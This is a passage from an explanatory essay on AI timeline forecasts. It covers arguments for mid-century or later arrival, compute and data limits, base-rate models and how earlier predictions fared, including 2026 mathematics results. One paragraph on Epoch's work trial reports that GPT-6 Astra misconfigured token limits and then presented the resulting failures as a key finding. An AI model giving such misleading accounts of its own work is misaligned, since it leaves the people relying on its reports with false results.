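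Raising the threshold cannot produce the same delay. If the speed-up doubled every five months, it would exceed a factor of 10^17 by 2050, which is meaningless for any real company. The trend has to slow, for example because companies can no longer get enough chips or electricity, or because governments stop them.

In August, Halstead gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after January 2050, even if development went as fast as technically feasible. Lifland gave a higher chance.

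A delay after the automation of AI research is easier to imagine. If the automated coder arrives in 2028 and AI surpasses people in general only in 2050, the later steps take 22 years, instead of the 1 to 1.75 years in the simulation. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment doesn't apply to those steps, because it concerns progress only in AI research. People who forecast late dates usually expect the delay in those steps, because data from outside AI research can take years to collect.

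## Reasons to expect mid-century or later

Anyone who expects AI to surpass people around 2050 or later has to explain why recent progress will slow down or stop short. Critics of the early dates have offered at least six reasons, some of which concern only when the economy and daily life will change, which could be decades after machines surpass people.

### Something essential is missing

One argument for a date of mid-century or later is that enlarging today's systems will not produce human-level general intelligence, and that researchers will need decades to find whatever is missing.

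The usual evidence for the first premise is a survey in a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. More than 60% thought that human-like reasoning would need symbolic methods, in which a program works with explicit rules and symbols. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

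The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, argues that a system trained to predict text does not learn how the physical world works, cannot plan by working out the consequences of its actions, and has no lasting memory. Melanie Mitchell, also a computer scientist, argues in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that people mistake success on a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence, and that they assume whatever is hard for a person must be hard for a machine, when the reverse is often true.

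Mathematical results from 2026 disprove one version of the argument, that systems built on language models can only recombine what they have read. By October, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and it could not have looked up the proofs because nobody had written them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped with some long-open problems and scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level questions. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

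Mitchell's warning still holds despite these results. Mathematics is very hard for people, but it is a good subject for training machines because a computer can check a proof. Ability still varies, even between technical fields. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored a record 170 for mathematics on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. LeCun's points about memory and the physical world also still partly apply, since models normally don't change their parameters as they work, and proving a theorem doesn't show that a machine can do physical work such as fixing a pipe.

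The second premise has much less support. The AAAI question was whether scaling would be enough, not how long the alternative would take. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect someone to find the missing idea within five years. The respondents' doubts also concern scaling alone, which no leading AI company is relying on. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, and reinforcement learning was an addition to text prediction.

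The remaining gap is also harder to describe than it was. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He still found areas where it fell well behind people, but simple errors and invented facts were no longer the main problem. His definition excludes physical work, dealing with people and, he says, most actual jobs.

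### Ten steps that must all succeed

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took a different route to a late date. They wrote for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges gave AGI a chance of roughly 10% to 45% by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split its arrival into ten necessary steps, estimated the chance of each given that the earlier ones succeed, and multiplied:

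| Step | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay recommended by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
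| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The result surprised both of them, including Sanders, who was working at OpenAI at the time. They conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", which raises the question of whether the method is fair.

A natural objection is that the steps are not independent. An AI that learns faster than people could help design the chips and the robots. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each of five technical steps has a 95% chance of success, and a 75% chance that it is slow, in which case each has a 30% chance. Averaged over both cases, a single step has a 46% chance, and five such steps multiply to about 2%. But the real chance that all five succeed is ten times higher:

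0.25 × 0.95^5 + 0.75 × 0.30^5 ≈ 20%

Multiplying the probabilities is valid, even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they estimated theirs this way. For example, they assume that a world on track to AGI builds chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does, but also has more regulation and a higher risk of war, so the adjustment raises some probabilities and lowers others.

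The dispute is therefore about whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted their numbers enough. They give their fifth step a 46% chance. In the invented example, someone who had seen four technical steps succeed should give the fifth a 93% chance, because four successes are strong evidence of being in the fast world.

Their lowest number, 16% for cost, depends on a very high estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. They thought current hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. That would leave a thousandfold gap, so to be cheap enough, an AGI would have to run on no more than about 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, which is far below that limit.

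Current models also run on far less computation. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters and needs at most two operations for each, or about 5 × 10^11 operations per token. Writing 100 tokens a second therefore takes at most about 5 × 10^13 operations per second, roughly one two-millionth of the lower brain estimate. Qwen3 is not an AGI, but a model that needed a thousand times more computation would still be within the limit.

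However, raising the probability of the cost step from 16% to 80% raises the final estimate only from 0.4% to 2%. The estimate stays low in large part because the target is demanding. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require companies to have deployed the systems at scale by 2043, and they say that an expensive superhuman AGI would not count. Such a machine would still have surpassed people in intelligence, and it needs only the first two steps, to which they give a combined chance of 24%, sixty times their final estimate. The steps on cost, robots and mass production mainly concern when AI will transform the economy.

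### Power, chips, money and data

In the long run, computing power certainly cannot keep growing several-fold a year, because power stations, chip factories and budgets do not grow that fast. If AI progress depends on that growth, it will slow too, which could delay the date when AI surpasses people.

Electricity is the most visible limit. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, mainly because of AI (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that this is twice the present amount and involves $4 trillion of spending, and that power grids are now a tighter bottleneck than AI chips. The agency counted 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand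 according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than current peak demand.

Doubling in about five years means growing about 15% a year, while the computation used in the largest training runs had been growing 3.6-fold a year. Developers made up the difference by using better processors, training for longer and giving each run a larger share of their machines. They cannot keep doing all of this, because a run that lasts for years would be obsolete before it finished.

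Spending has a similar limit. Four trillion dollars over five years is $800 billion a year. If that amount doubled every year, it would exceed the output of the world economy, roughly $120 trillion, within eight years.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI considered power, chips, data and the delays in moving information between processors, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Most of 2026's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. At 3.6-fold growth a year, developers would need about six years to achieve the 2,000-fold increase from 10^26 to 2 × 10^29.

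Text may run out sooner. Epoch AI estimates the stock of useful public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, roughly eight times what Qwen3's developers used, which leaves room for only three more doublings. Developers can add text written by models, as Qwen's did, and in reinforcement learning a model generates its own practice material. But this works best where a computer can check the answers. Davidson, who extended Cotra's model, expects data bottlenecks to slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, according to the title of a September 2026 article listed on Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page.

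The main reply is that better algorithms can replace more computation. The effect on dates is easy to calculate. Suppose electricity for training grows by 15% a year and processors do 40% more operations with each unit of electricity, so that computation grows 1.6-fold a year. Start from 10^26 operations in 2026, count Epoch AI's threefold yearly gain from algorithms since 2020, and take the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra's middle estimate of what training a transformative AI requires:

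| Computation grows each year | Algorithmic efficiency grows each year | Anchor reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 2031 |
| 1.6-fold | 3-fold | 2034 |
| 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 2041 |
| 1.6-fold | not at all | 2053 |

A power shortage alone delays the date by about three years. These inputs give a date after 2050 only if algorithms almost completely stop improving.

Slower growth in computing power could also slow progress in algorithms, though, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and some of the best ones help only in very large runs. This argument probably depends most on how closely the two kinds of progress are tied. If AI takes over much of the research before the early 2030s, the limits on computing power may arrive too late to matter much. Otherwise, progress could become much slower just as AI gets close to surpassing human intelligence. Someone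 who takes these limits seriously could therefore have an early median forecast and still give a substantial chance to dates after 2050.

### Benchmarks, real work and slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow a gradual path. They distinguish inventing a method, building useful products with it, and changing how people and organisations work. Progress in the first can be fast while the others take decades. Their historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for a motor, and the large gains came some forty years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

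Their case contains two arguments with different conclusions:

- Tests measure tidy tasks, and jobs are messy. AI is therefore further from matching people than its scores suggest.
- Organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The economic effects will therefore come long after AI has the ability.

Epoch AI tested the first of these on its own work. In an October trial described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Epoch graded the models by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

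Hong and colleagues warn that 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met mostly the easier requirements. A mistake by GPT-6 Astra illustrates what the harder ones can involve. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up would have believed a false result. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

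A second round in November had the same overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of test scores. This gap is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, since it shows that models with nearly the same test scores can differ greatly in usefulness. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Two Claude models did reach contractor level, but not employee level, at analysing a data centre.

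These results count against the claim that AI had already surpassed skilled people by late 2026, but they are much weaker evidence for the 2050 date. An employer cannot hand a task over to AI while everything it produces needs correcting, so steady improvement may automate almost nothing for years and then a great deal at once. Epoch has already dropped the task of making a basic chart from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and the staff now partly automate it. Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own work in February, and AI failed at every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade. METR's open-ended tasks, which Kapoor welcomed, should show whether AI is catching up on messy work.

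Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason to doubt that machines will far outperform people. They think human limits matter less in many real tasks than most people suppose, because chance or other people's behaviour limits how well anyone can do. For example, they predicted that AI would not forecast elections much better than trained teams of people. This argument is about whether AI will surpass people at such tasks at all, and testing the prediction takes many elections.

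Slow adoption cannot delay the date at which AI surpasses people under the definition of HLMI, because that definition does not require adoption. It can slightly delay AGI as LEAP defines it, because that has to be a commercial product. It also does little to slow the automation of AI research, which requires only a few AI companies to change how they work, and they are the most eager adopters. Slow adoption would matter more if later progress depended on experience from hospitals, factories and courts, because models could not learn from work they were not allowed to do.

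### Base rates

Other ambitious technologies took a long time to develop, and most years of work on them ended without success. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asks what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they know only that people have been trying to build it since 1956 and have not yet succeeded. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

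A simple starting point is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for events with an unknown but constant chance. After *n* failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). Counting each year as an attempt, 64 years of failure up to 2020 give a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But the rule also implies that in 1956 researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

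Davidson therefore lets the user choose the starting chance:

chance that the next attempt succeeds = 1 ÷ (N + n ÷ v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first attempt, *n* is the number of failures so far, and *v* sets how slowly failures reduce the estimate. Davidson prefers a *v* of about 1. For N he considered several groups of comparable developments. One group was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and his 11 examples took a median of 75 years. He settled on an N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as the central value, and described all the comparisons as fairly weak.

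With N = 300 and 64 failed years, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 364. To get the chance by the end of 2036, multiply the chances of failure for each of the 16 years. Nearly everything cancels:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 96%

That leaves about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance by 2050 is less than 8%, and it does not reach 50% until 2383. Each further year without AGI moves the 50% date two years later, because a year has passed and the estimated yearly chance of success has also fallen.

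An attempt need not be a calendar year. If each given increase in researchers' total work counts as an attempt, the central estimate for 2036 rises to 8%, and if each increase in computing power does, it rises to 15%, because both have grown quickly. Davidson mixed these versions, gave an initial weight of 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible (20% in the low estimate), and reached these results:

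| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The argument from base rates is the most pessimistic of the six. Even on its high estimate, AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2100.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains Davidson's model as a sequence of yes-or-no trials. A commenter on the LessWrong version accepted that as a rough description but objected to the starting chance, arguing that nobody can say what the "first trial" of AGI was, let alone give it a sensible probability. This is a serious problem because Davidson found that the starting chance affects the answer more than anything else.

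A larger problem, which Davidson lists as a weakness, is that the method leaves out how close researchers are to AGI. He meant the result as a starting point that people should adjust with other evidence. His central estimate of 8% by 2036 is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 11.5. If the AI systems of 2026 were 20 times as likely to exist in a world that gets AGI by 2036 as in one that doesn't, the odds would become 20 to 11.5, or about 63%. The factor of 20 is invented, but the example shows that someone can start from a low base rate and still expect AGI early. Someone who still gives 8% has to treat the progress since 2020 as almost no evidence.

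### A deliberate slowdown

The early forecasts from the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and respondents to the researcher surveys were told to ignore major disruptions when estimating when HLMI would arrive. If governments or companies are likely to intervene, the true dates are later.

A deliberate slowdown became a more serious possibility in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a slowdown now. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

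It also contains the best reply to the argument. The signatories say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Many signatories also expect success soon. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that the leading companies are very close to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. People who thought this was decades away would have less reason to ask in 2026 for a way to slow down.

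How much a slowdown matters depends on how long it lasts. A two-year pause moves a forecast of 2030 to 2032. Suppose a forecaster gives AI an 85% chance of surpassing people by 2050 if nobody intervenes. For her overall chance to fall below 50%, she would have to think it at least 41% likely that a halt continues past 2050:

0.85 × (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.50

Such a halt would have to last over twenty years and cover every country able to train advanced models. If better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed, more and more organisations could break it.

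Wars and other disasters could also cause delays. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 38% chance of avoiding all five of the derailments they consider, which include regulation. Someone who accepted that estimate and was certain that the technology would otherwise be ready should therefore give their version of AGI only a 38% chance by 2043. Many of these delays would affect deployment more than invention, however. A law against replacing doctors with AI would postpone the effects of a machine that is better than any doctor, but only limits on training and research would postpone its invention.

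### Whether anyone can justify a date

Bengio once argued that there was no scientific basis for putting dates on AI's future progress. He wrote *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science* in response to a January 2022 newspaper article, which quoted predictions that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029 and would be a billion times smarter by mid-century. He replied that AI researchers did not agree about the future pace of progress. Research can stagnate for decades, as the search for a unified theory of physical forces has, or leap ahead after a breakthrough such as deep learning. He argued that people should be warier of a prediction the more precise it seems.

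This is a good argument against precise forecasts, but it doesn't support a late date. If nobody can predict breakthroughs, nobody can rule one out next year, and 2050 has no better basis than 2029. In the essay, Bengio wanted governments to start regulating powerful technologies at once because the pace was unknown, which would make little sense if uncertainty about the date were a reason to expect a late one.

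Bengio also pointed out that many computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow, which could limit how far machines get ahead of people. Human minds face the same obstacle, so it hardly affects when machines move ahead.

Within about eighteen months, Bengio changed his mind about giving dates. After OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, he told the United States Senate in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates for human-level AI from decades or even centuries to a few years or decades. His own estimate that year was 5 to 20 years, a wide range in keeping with his warning about precision, but one that ends in 2043.

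## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Several of the dates predicted for human-level AI have already passed. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which is close to the modern definition of HLMI. The same year, in his paper on the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century.

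Alan Turing had set an easier target in 1950, predicting that by about 2000 a computer would fool people 30% of the time in a short typed conversation. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) begins its review of AI predictions with this forecast. None of these three predictions came true on time.

The founders of the field had been even more hopeful. The researchers who proposed the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, where AI got its name, expected significant progress in a single summer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the proposal wildly inaccurate, but think it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whose criticism antagonised AI researchers, was much closer to the truth, so credentials were a poor guide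 to whom to believe in this case.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Famous mistakes are easy to remember, so they can make the whole record look worse than it is. Armstrong and Sotala used a broader collection. Two researchers had searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year:

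- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the prediction combined several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's.
- If the forecaster dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

These rules can distort what people meant. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule could put their forecasts 50 years apart.

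Forecasters' dates often differed by fifty years, but about a third of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made (21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, and 13 of the other 33). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent forecasters could well be repeating their predecessors' mistakes.

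Forecasts may cluster around twenty years because a date that close makes a researcher's work seem important but can't be proved wrong before the researcher retires. But an honest forecaster could also give the same answer year after year. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year should put the 50% date about 23 years away, since 0.97^23 ≈ 0.5. If AI has not arrived a decade later and the yearly chance still looks like 3%, the 50% date should again be about 23 years away.

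Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected death, about 17% would have fallen that close. If the suspicion were right, older forecasters should also predict much shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait.

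### Errors in the dataset

The most damaging finding in the 2012 paper, that experts' predicted dates looked no different from anyone else's, was based on a misread spreadsheet. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding in 2014.

According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the dataset recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, not whether the forecaster was an expert. "Expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. It covered AI researchers who gave a date on intuition and journalists who relied on what researchers said, but not AI researchers who used a model. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Schmidhuber all appeared on both sides of the comparison. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and explained that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about what the data meant.

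Armstrong then compared the predictions by the forecaster's field:

| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although some contain only a handful of people and the table cannot show which group is most accurate. After the correction, every group except "others" still tends to predict AI in 10 to 25 years.

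AI Impacts removed duplicates and doubtful entries from the 95 predictions, leaving 65. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Public predictions were roughly a decade earlier than the answers similar people gave in surveys, perhaps because people with a surprising view are more eager to announce it.

The cleaned data suggest that the earliest forecasters were too optimistic. All six predictions made before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, the median wait in the whole dataset. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time.

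But those six may not have been typical of their field. In the early 1970s Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists, and his results suggest that most of them correctly expected no human-level AI by 2014. The original dataset counted his whole survey as one prediction. These more cautious forecasts are mostly forgotten, although Simon's became famous.

### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

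In the past two years forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake. Todd scored predictions about 18 months of progress, including some he had made himself as a member of the LEAP panel:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | LEAP experts: 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
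| METR's 80% time horizon | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Economic output and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

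The experts' FrontierMath forecast comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). FrontierMath consists of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Forecasters had underestimated progress on it before. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, OpenAI's o3 scored 24% at the end of 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025.

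The time-horizon forecast became outdated while the panel was still making it. The Forecasting Research Institute gave panelists a starting figure of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The experts forecast 3.4 hours by the end of December, which would require the horizon to double about once every seven months. That was the average pace between 2019 and early 2025, but horizons had since been doubling about every four months or faster. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, before the survey closed.

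The experts also gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Superforecasters expected it in 2028 and the public in 2037. Yet a horizon of three hours in April 2026 would reach eight hours in about February 2027, even if it doubled only every seven months.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and they probably apply to other forecasters too. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also tended to judge gains in scores by percentage points, so he treated a rise from 2% to 4% like a rise from 10% to 12%. When scores grow by a steady factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

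Leaders of AI companies were mostly the only group to expect faster progress than occurred. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen. In 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* stressed that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. On the measures in the table, the leaders' forecasts have so far been closer to the actual results than the panel's.

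Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so these results favor his own argument. Most of them are easy to check, though. He also reports that his median forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

### The forecast for mathematics

Researchers' forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when it would be feasible for AI to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The combined answer was 27 years, or 2050. In the December 2024 round, the median forecast for such a problem was about 2054.

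AI solved one less than two years later:

- **May 2026.** An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.
- **8 September.** OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.
- **6 October.** OpenAI released results on 372 open problems.
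- **20 November.** Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, to illustrate how hard it is to predict when someone will have a new insight. They argued that if AI also requires new insights, predicting when it will arrive is even harder, because nobody knows what those insights are. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a computer has verified the proof of the hypothesis.

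The May result had already met another milestone early. The 2023 respondents had expected AI to produce a theorem worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2045. A mathematician writing in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, "without any hesitation". The mathematician also bet that progress would not level off and that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected, and within four months this was clearly right.

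A single surprise does not prove that a forecast was unreasonable, because unlikely events sometimes happen. If the 2024 respondents thought the chance was the same every year, their median of 2054 implied about a 4% chance by September 2026. LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance by 2030, so the early proof surprised them much less. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027.

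Definitions matter here too. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast among seventeen forecasters was December 2035. A proof that a mathematician finds with Claude would not count, however important it is.

Human researchers also still choose the problems, supply the first strategies and make sense of the results, according to VentureBeat. AI still fails on most hard problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 372 results came from about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems its model tried. But each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, a price few mathematicians could match.

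### Dates that came too early

Recent forecasters have also been too optimistic at times. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that tracks public predictions, lists his forecast as missed. Epoch AI's trial confirms this, because almost a year after Musk's deadline, none of the models met the trial's standard for employees on any task.

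In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because he thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Between 2014 and 2023 the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there was still a shortage in 2025. Hinton's advice was bad, but the headcount is a less direct test of his prediction about deep learning. Hospitals may still need more radiologists even if machines read scans better than they do, because radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures.

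By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts, and only one had come true. It predicted that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in 2025. This record does not mean that forecasters usually predict AI milestones too early, because the site deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, and those tend to be about early dates.

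*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, was much closer. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change predicted to take 12 months takes about 18. Averaging by groups of similar predictions gives 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August 2026, the authors' estimate of the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%.

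The scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It projected $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. But the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, which drives the later events in the story, was well behind the scenario's schedule in August, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

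Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he examined, but notes that it described the path its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median. Forecasts of AI dates have a long tail of late years, so the most likely date comes before the median. A scenario based on the most likely path will therefore usually predict events too early, even if its authors are well calibrated.

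### From mathematics to all human work

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks people have been too slow to draw conclusions from these results. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said it was time to panic if AI solved Millennium Prize problems. He objects to people who set a new test each time AI passes the old one. He is right that anyone who chose this milestone in advance should now change their mind somewhat, though that doesn't establish that the milestone was a good one.

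Researchers in the 2023 survey seem to have misjudged the order in which AI would reach different milestones. They expected HLMI by 2047 and a solution to a long-standing mathematics problem by 2050. Since HLMI covers every task, they were in effect treating the mathematics as one of the last things machines would learn. If they had been right about the order, machines would by now do almost everything else better than people. Instead, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis before any machine could wire a new house, which the same researchers had expected ten years before the proof.

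Todd's results were similarly uneven. The largest surprises were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Forecasts for the use of AI at work were only a little too low, and the forecast of no large economic effect was right. The misses on FrontierMath, programming, time horizons and famous proofs largely share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that experts disagree about whether these gains will carry over to other fields.

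Even in mathematics, solving problems is only part of the work. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, describe it as a proxy for deeper goals such as insight and new concepts. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) likewise says that the creative core of mathematics is discovering and understanding concepts. But it also asks how anyone can dismiss the possibility that AI will surpass people at all cognitive tasks, now that it can solve problems that defeated generations of mathematicians. These proofs remove a reason to think that some kinds of thought are beyond AI, but they don't show how long it will take AI to achieve the other kinds.

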